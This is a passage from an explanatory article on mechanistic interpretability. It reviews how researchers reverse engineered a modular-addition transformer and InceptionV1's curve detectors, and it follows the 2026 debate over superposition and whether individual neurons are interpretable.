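| Neuromodulators | At least 53 pairs seem to signal only outside synapses; slower effects are mostly unmapped | The 2025 model represents them by a single current in each cell | Missing from both 2024 models |
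| Plasticity (lasting changes with experience) | Responses varied between trials and worms, and plasticity may be one cause | Mostly models of how cells regulate their own excitability | Missing from both 2024 models; Liu had to try a range of learning rates |

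## A network that learned modular addition: the algorithm and how it formed

Researchers can inspect all of a trained network's weights and activations, but they still have to work out what the numbers do. They have come closest to a full explanation with a small transformer that performs modular addition on two whole numbers, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

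### The task and the late jump

The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. With modulus *p*, the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. Nanda and colleagues chose *p* = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of inputs, and trained the network on 30 per cent of them. The network had one attention layer with four heads, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of 512 neurons. Elhage and colleagues had left MLP layers out of their models. The network had about 226,000 weights in total.

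The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the other pairs, as it would if it had memorized the answers. Its accuracy on those other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent at around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

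### The algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once. On each circle, the angle of the number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. Each number is *k* places further round than the one before, so consecutive numbers are neighbours when *k* = 1 and 14 places apart when *k* = 14.

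The embedding matrix turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for *b*. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

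cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The last step is easy for a network because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every input and can be weights. The result is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds the results from all its circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

Modulus 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. With *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 51.4 degrees, which puts 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is one step round the circle, which is the position of 1. The table shows each candidate's score at the three frequencies that modulus 7 allows.

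| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With modulus 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 on a single circle, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies puts the right answer well ahead.

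### The evidence

Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell with surprising regularity as the inputs changed. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding matrix, and the later layers used five of them (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the MLP neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the total size of these weights.

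The activations also fitted the algorithm. For each of the ten patterns, a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in what the neurons contributed. For the cosine at *k* = 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) and −43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), which is very nearly the first identity multiplied by 44.

Finally, the team did ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten patterns from what the neurons passed on raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that random guessing would give. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from short trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

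These ablations are much more informative than the lesions on the 6502 chip, because the team had a hypothesis about which components should matter. Those components were frequencies, each spread over many neurons, so disabling neurons one at a time would probably not have revealed them. The account is still slightly incomplete. If the network improves when researchers remove the parts they haven't explained, those parts had some effect, even if only a slightly harmful one. The formulas also fitted the other 79 neurons less well.

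### How the algorithm formed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and the five frequencies contributed nothing. From 1,400 to 9,400 epochs, the network relied on the frequencies more and more, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as the memorised answers disappeared. So the algorithm had formed gradually, well before it was visible in the network's behaviour.

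The team attributes this to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or another limit on the weights never made the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers who treated grokking as a competition between two circuits correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses that ability. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, though, and their two measures depend on already knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

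### The Clock and the Pizza

Later the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and reported that very similar networks learn a different one. They used modulus 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it added its two inputs. The constant-attention network has no easy way to multiply cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*), which the Clock requires.

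It can, however, take the point halfway between *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc like slices of pizza. The score for a candidate is then

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. With modulus 7 and *k* = 1, that distance is 0.62 for 3 and 5. It is only 0.22 for 2 and 6, which have the same sum but lie almost opposite each other, so the network can easily get this pair wrong. Other circles help, since at *k* = 2 the distance for 2 and 6 is 0.90.

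Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with constant attention and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They also checked whether small changes to the first and second inputs' coordinates affected the output in the same way, as they should under the Pizza, where only the midpoint matters. The similarity was 99 per cent in this network and 33 per cent in the standard one. As they gradually changed constant attention to normal attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later.

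All these networks answered every test pair correctly, so their behaviour could not have revealed the difference, just as the crab's rhythm does not reveal its synapses. Most of them may have used neither algorithm, because only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers, and about a tenth of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

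### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a set and the two sets share only one member. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but the neurons at each frequency still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on their circle, and a few such sets are enough to identify it. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks with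 no attention.

Whether this makes them one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. At a high enough level they are the same, just as a cash register that counts in decimal does the same thing as one that counts in binary. But predicting which pairs a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing about the Pizza's weakness with opposite numbers.

A second paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and claims that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. In a Clock, the combined points should lie on the rim of the circle, while a Pizza's midpoints fill the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the network that Zhong's team had published as a Clock and found that the inputs to its neurons formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, their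 measures showed almost no difference between those with normal attention and those with constant attention.

This is good evidence against the Clock as an account of the middle of the network, at least for modulus 59. It is less clearly evidence against Nanda and colleagues' account of the output. Their formula, which has no term for the distance between *a* and *b*, explained 95 per cent of the variation in their network's scores, compared with 75 per cent in Zhong's Pizza network. The five frequencies and the final scoring step are therefore better supported than the claim about how the network combines its two inputs. Other researchers have mostly kept the original account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to modular multiplication, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still treats the Clock as what Nanda's network does.

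### Explaining a network by its history

Experts' years of disagreement about such a small network raise the question of whether working backward from the finished product is the best way to understand one. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) objects to studying only the final state. Knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved, for example, rules out the old European belief that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and raised the chick out of hospitality. Networks may likewise contain structures that were useful only early in training, like the human tailbone, or that were only ever side effects. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several versions of the network saved during training.

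Zhong's Pizza network may contain such a leftover. Besides its three main circles, it had three others that seemed designed to help with opposite pairs. The main three alone were 99.7 per cent accurate, and the other three alone only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles helped early in training and that weight decay then made them nearly irrelevant. Someone who saw only the finished network could easily credit them with a purpose they no longer have.

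Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims need no history at all. Nanda's study also shows how much a history can depend on reverse engineering. For 8,000 epochs, the loss on unseen pairs gave almost no sign that anything was happening, and the team could see the algorithm forming only because they knew its final form.

### Working forward from the training data

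A more ambitious approach derives the mechanism from the training itself. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that finding sines and cosines in a network does not explain why training produced them. Their explanation starts from the data, where for any fixed *a* the correct answer is *b* shifted by *a* places. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, and they show that, while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron therefore grows almost independently of the others. Usually one outgrows the rest, and weight decay eliminates neurons in which none grows fast enough. In a test with modulus 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a main frequency, and their simplified equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93 per cent of these.

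The same reasoning gives predictions for other tasks. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 3 XOR 5 (011 and 101) is 110, or 6. For XOR, the predicted patterns are made of +1s and −1s instead of smooth waves. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found neurons with these patterns.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a two-layer network without attention learns modular addition and how the trained network computes it. Each neuron's output favours the right answer but includes errors specific to that neuron. Adding the outputs of many neurons cancels most of these errors but leaves false peaks at twice each input, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For inputs 3 and 5 with modulus 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 3. The analysis also explains why replacing the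 trained neurons' activation function with *x*² or |*x*| kept accuracy perfect, while *x* or *x*³ reduced it to about 4 per cent, roughly chance for the paper's modulus of 23.

The XOR result is the best evidence here that researchers can predict part of a mechanism without working backward from the trained network, but its scope is narrow. The equations are approximations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they hold throughout training. The networks have only two layers, and their task can be written in one line of algebra. Researchers also had to examine the trained network's internals to check the prediction.

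### Understanding the recipe instead

Two years after the chip study, Kording and Timothy Lillicrap drew a more radical conclusion in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand the code, yet nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers should try to understand the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

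They argue that to understand something, people need to compress it into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. By contrast, no known short set of rules gives strong play at Go. A network that recognises objects has to contain many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts can't be shortened, so no description of the network can be both short and accurate.

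Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers should do well where the world is simple, and modular addition is simple in this way. A few lines of trigonometry describe most of what the network's 226,000 weights do. A short description seems to become possible at grokking, since *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a network's internal complexity typically falls at that point. The success with modular addition therefore doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording's argument about networks that recognise objects or play Go.

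The weaker part of their argument is the claim that the recipe is a substitute. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture, or just a different random start, could lead to a different algorithm. Someone who knows the recipe only in outline therefore cannot tell which algorithm a particular network uses, and finding a fault in that network requires knowing about the network itself. Researchers can also understand part of a network without having a short description of the whole. For example, induction heads continue repeated sequences by a method that can be explained in one sentence, whatever facts the rest of the model contains.

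### A theory of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a full theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics". They expect it to resemble physics because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through space, and because everything about the process can be measured. They cite five kinds of progress, including simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, and simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data.

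The theory would mostly describe averages and other summary statistics. Simon and colleagues say it should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They compare the theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. That seems right, since a law that predicts a model's loss from its size doesn't reveal what any attention head does. Lillicrap and Kording doubted a similar comparison, because temperature is a useful summary of a gas only when its atoms are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is a problem for explaining a particular trained network by its averages, but it matters less for a general theory of training.

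### Systems that need no reverse engineering

Engineers could also avoid the problem by building systems that people understand from the start. A 2022 forum post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, contrasts deep learning with what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "well-founded AI". Deep learning produces advanced systems that nobody understands well, though reverse engineering might make them better understood. Well-founded systems are understood but less advanced, and better engineering might improve them. According to the post, competition favours deep learning, while safety favours the well-founded approach.

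Anyone can write a one-line program for modular addition, but people train networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a cat. One commenter also argued that engineers would need some reverse engineering even for a large, well-documented program they wrote themselves, because it would still contain bugs and interactions they never intended. The undefined instruction codes of the 6502, a chip its designers understood thoroughly, are a small example. The reply was that the real obstacle is people's limited ability to follow an explanation of anything so complex, and that there is no reason to expect reverse engineering to overcome it more easily than engineering would. This is a fair point, because people might not be able to use even a complete account of a network's mechanism.

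The company Goodfire proposes a compromise in its statement of aims, *intentional design*. It wants to use interpretability tools during training to control what a network learns from each example, working with gradient descent rather than against it. This plan relies on reverse engineering even more heavily than studying a finished network does, because if the tools gave a wrong account of what the network was learning, the training would go wrong too.

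## An image network read neuron by neuron, and read again six years later

Lillicrap and Kording argued that no description of a network that recognises objects can be both short and accurate. InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, is such a network. It sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds, and anyone can download its weights. A group at OpenAI studied it so closely that it became the field's model organism, much as *E. coli* is for biologists. In 2020 the group reported that many of its neurons made sense but that some responded to unrelated things. In 2026 one member, Nick Cammarata, re-examined the network and concluded that the group had misread it.

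### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, modeled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, and the group accepted that some of their own might be wrong too.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claimed that networks consist of understandable features, each corresponding to a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. It also claimed that the weights between features form circuits, and that people can read algorithms off these weights. Its last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

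Some of the features surprised the researchers. One family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. Nobody had looked for these neurons, but they help find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

The evidence for universality was much weaker. The group had found curve detectors in four networks with different architectures, and called this evidence anecdotal. If universality is false, they wrote, studying networks is like studying cells in a world where every species has its own organelles. Researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important networks.

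Olah and colleagues also wanted to change how researchers judge this kind of work. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods and others wanted user studies, but both mainly measure whether a method is useful. The group proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could disprove. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They admitted that claims this precise cover only tiny parts of a network.

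### Ten neurons that detect curves

The group's most thorough study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in an early layer, 3b. Each responds most to curves at one orientation, and together they cover almost the full circle. To test whether the neurons really detect curves, the group first adjusted the pixels of an image until a neuron fired as strongly as possible. The result was a curve every time, even when they pushed the procedure to produce varied images. This is better evidence than the tuning curves from the 6502 chip. A transistor there could follow a pixel's brightness because both depended on the stage of the game, whereas everything in the optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire.

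The team then looked at the photographs that most excited one neuron, number 379, and found that it was responding to curves in them. They established this by tracing which neurons in the previous layer had contributed. Many of the photographs showed clocks, so an observer might otherwise have taken the neuron for a clock detector. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which made neurons fire at up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes made a large one.

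Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to each. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. But it fired in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and often for images in which Cammarata saw no curve.

The team argued that weak firings should count for less, so it weighted each firing by its strength. In an invented example, a neuron fires at strength 1 for 1,000 images without a clear curve and at strength 20 for 60 images with one. The images with clear curves account for less than 6 per cent of the firings but 1,200 of the 2,200 units of activation, or 55 per cent. The real figure for neuron 379, counting imperfect curves, was also 55 per cent. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That may be right, since closer inspection turned up faint curves that Cammarata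 had missed, but a sceptic could still say that nearly half of the neuron's activation is unexplained.

### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two neurons respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence that a curve is passing through each point along the arc. When they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

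Suppose a simplified detector, with invented numbers, has five positions along its arc. At each position, early detectors of the same orientation have a weight of 1, and those of the opposite orientation have a weight of −1. A matching curve makes the same-orientation detectors fire at 1 in all five positions, for a total of 5. A straight line might set off only two of them, for a total of 2. A curve bending the other way sets off the opposite-orientation detectors and gives −5, which the neuron turns into 0. The weak response to straight lines comes from the same algorithm as the strong response to curves, so it is not evidence of a second function.

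*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, describes the hand-made version that impressed Kästner and Crook. It compares the hand-made neurons with the trained ones on artificial curves of various radii and orientations. Colour and texture affected the hand-made neurons more than the trained ones, which are mostly insensitive to them. So the test supports the team's account of how the network detects a curve's shape, but does not show that the account explains everything these neurons do.

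The team expected to understand the ten neurons in a week, but it took them months, although they say the basic idea was clear at first glance.

### Cats, cars and dogs

Other neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues called these polysemantic. Neuron 55 in a later layer, 4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the optimised images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies.

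A neuron can respond to different-looking things without being polysemantic. In InceptionV1, separate pathways detect dogs' heads facing left and right, and a later neuron responds to either, so it still detects one kind of thing, dogs' heads. The group had more trouble with neuron 406 in layer 4a, which seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. They eventually realised that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

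To explain polysemantic neurons, Olah and colleagues pointed to a circuit for cars. One neuron detects a car by combining windows at the top of a patch with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another clean car neuron. The group called this superposition and suggested that the network was storing more features than it had neurons.

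A toy example with two neurons shows how this could work. A terrier makes the first neuron fire at 1, a spaniel makes the second fire at 1, and a car makes both fire at 1. In the next layer, a unit that adds the two and subtracts 1 gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Another unit, which subtracts the second from the first, gives 1 for a terrier and 0 for a car. Two neurons can therefore carry three features. The scheme fails if a terrier and a spaniel are in the same picture, because together they produce the same activations as a car, so it suits features that rarely occur together. In a large layer, features can outnumber neurons by much more, because a layer of *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

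Superposition would make a network hard to read neuron by neuron. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly. They trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a longer list of features, and studied those features instead. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that they gave up two advantages of direct reading. It needs no second trained model, and it identifies neurons in the network itself, which an experimenter can then remove.

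The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps at some orientations, which *Curve Detectors* partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. We would expect these results if the network had spread some curve features over several neurons.

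### Cammarata's second reading

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the evidence for superposition had been a mistake. The essay, which Cammarata calls informal, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are the right units to study and that researchers do not need to untangle them first.

Cammarata first challenges the car circuit, which he and Olah found in 2019. It was the only example of superposition they published, and the only one he ever saw. He now says no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car. In the toy example, this would mean that the next layer has no unit that adds the two neurons and subtracts 1. A network gains nothing by storing a feature it never retrieves, so if Cammarata is right, the circuit is not an example of superposition.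 He also says he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. This is weaker evidence, because most researchers who might have found one had moved on to studying second models.

According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share. In 2020, he and his co-authors had rejected this kind of common property as an explanation.

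The strongest evidence in the essay comes from networks that Cammarata trained himself. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He blames faults in the architecture that made the late layers "overflow", and weak tools that made them look even worse. He then kept the network's size and training data the same but made changes that engineers have adopted since InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in this version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones drew coarser distinctions rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had a neuron for each.

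If neurons became polysemantic because the network had too few of them, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have had the same problem. Cammarata's result is therefore good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not explain the polysemantic neurons in the last layer. It is weaker evidence about what the original network's neurons do, since the corrected version is a different network. The percentage also depends on the judgement of what is "easily interpretable" by someone who already had a view.

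### How a neuron comes to mean several things

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing, and explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new responses during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination of "iy" and "do it yourself" arbitrary.

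Superposition and recursive generalization can produce neurons that look alike. Under superposition, the network could have paired cars with almost anything that rarely appears beside them, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to is little help in guessing the others. The others are easier to guess under recursive generalization, because each response develops from the one before it.

An ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things, but training history offers some protection against false links. The proposed path gains support if the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", and is wrong if the order was reversed. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to things related to what they already responded to. Saphra asked for this kind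 of evidence when she objected to studying only finished networks.

### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models, for which two studies in 2023 had been discouraging. In one, the median neuron in a small model at Anthropic scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

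Neurons in many newer models can take negative as well as positive values, and the two signs often have different roles, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These estimates are based on different models and a different standard from the 2023 figures, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure how much interpretability has improved.

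The estimate also depends on how strongly a neuron must fire for the firing to count. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic*, and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. It has one job if only strong firings count, but if weak ones count too, it has either several jobs or one rather loose job, depending on the judge. Counting only strong firings, and in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. He says that he included a single figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and that the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

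Tools can also make a neuron's firings look less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings seemed unrelated because the tool analyzed only the words that came before, when the neuron had fired because the next word was "boat".

### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many MLP blocks ("experts") for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong firings.

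They then grouped each neuron's important firings by which other components caused and used them. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. One responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and it is hard to say whether that makes them related.

In the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is quite an easy test, because a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73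 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

### Replies

Some researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers can know what makes each neuron fire without knowing how millions of them produce an answer, much as Lazebnik's biologists could list the parts without knowing how they worked together.

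Other critics tested or questioned the details:

- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.
- testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and argues that the difficulty of the task depends on the texts researchers choose.

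The first result means that explaining a single prediction takes more work in a larger model, even if every neuron is easy to understand. It does not bear directly on superposition, because a model could use many neurons that each have one job. The second objection is more serious for people who want to use interpretability for safety. A neuron that seems to have one role on ordinary text may have another in the rare situation they are worried about, and an average over billions of ordinary tokens could easily hide that role.

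Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two readings. A transformer has a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors expects superposition, a form of compression, in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space. She doesn't expect it among the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need other tools for the rest of the model.

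### What a neuron adds

Shortly after the companion paper, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which an automatic description based on the inputs had missed.

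In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons without each neuron mixing unrelated concepts.

Neurons may also have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

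Even researchers who train a second model may partly be rediscovering neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP layer using a list of features, and found that many of these features closely match single neurons. For those features, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature would fire with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

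### What would decide between the readings

Everyone in the dispute over InceptionV1 has had access to the same weights and photographs. Both interpretations persisted because few people had run experiments that could distinguish between them, though several such experiments are possible.

For the car circuit, Cammarata says that no later neuron both responds when the dog neurons fire in the car's pattern and stays quiet when each fires alone. Finding one such neuron would disprove the claim. An opponent can search every weight in the network for candidates, then test each one by setting the dog neurons' activations directly.

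The question about the cat-and-car neuron should be even easier to settle with the methods of *Curve Detectors*. If the neuron responds to a V shape, it should fire for plain drawings of a V, and fire less for pictures of cats and cars with the V edited out. The V explanation also has to account for the cat legs. If the neuron doesn't respond to drawn Vs but fires for whiskers and for shiny metal separately, the 2020 reading was right.

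For neurons in general, researchers could mix pairs of things that share a neuron with random pairs, and ask judges to rate how closely each pair is related without telling them which pairs are which. Superposition predicts that the real pairs will look little more related than the random ones and will seldom occur together in the training data, whereas recursive generalization predicts that the real pairs will be clearly related. This test would be fairer than asking someone who already knows that two things share a neuron whether they have anything in common.

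Even a clear result would need careful wording, because a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but the reverse is not true. In a layer with two neurons and two features, for example, the first feature might raise the activation of both neurons, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons are then polysemantic, although the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not prove superposition, but showing that nearly all neurons each respond to a single feature would be strong evidence against it in that layer.

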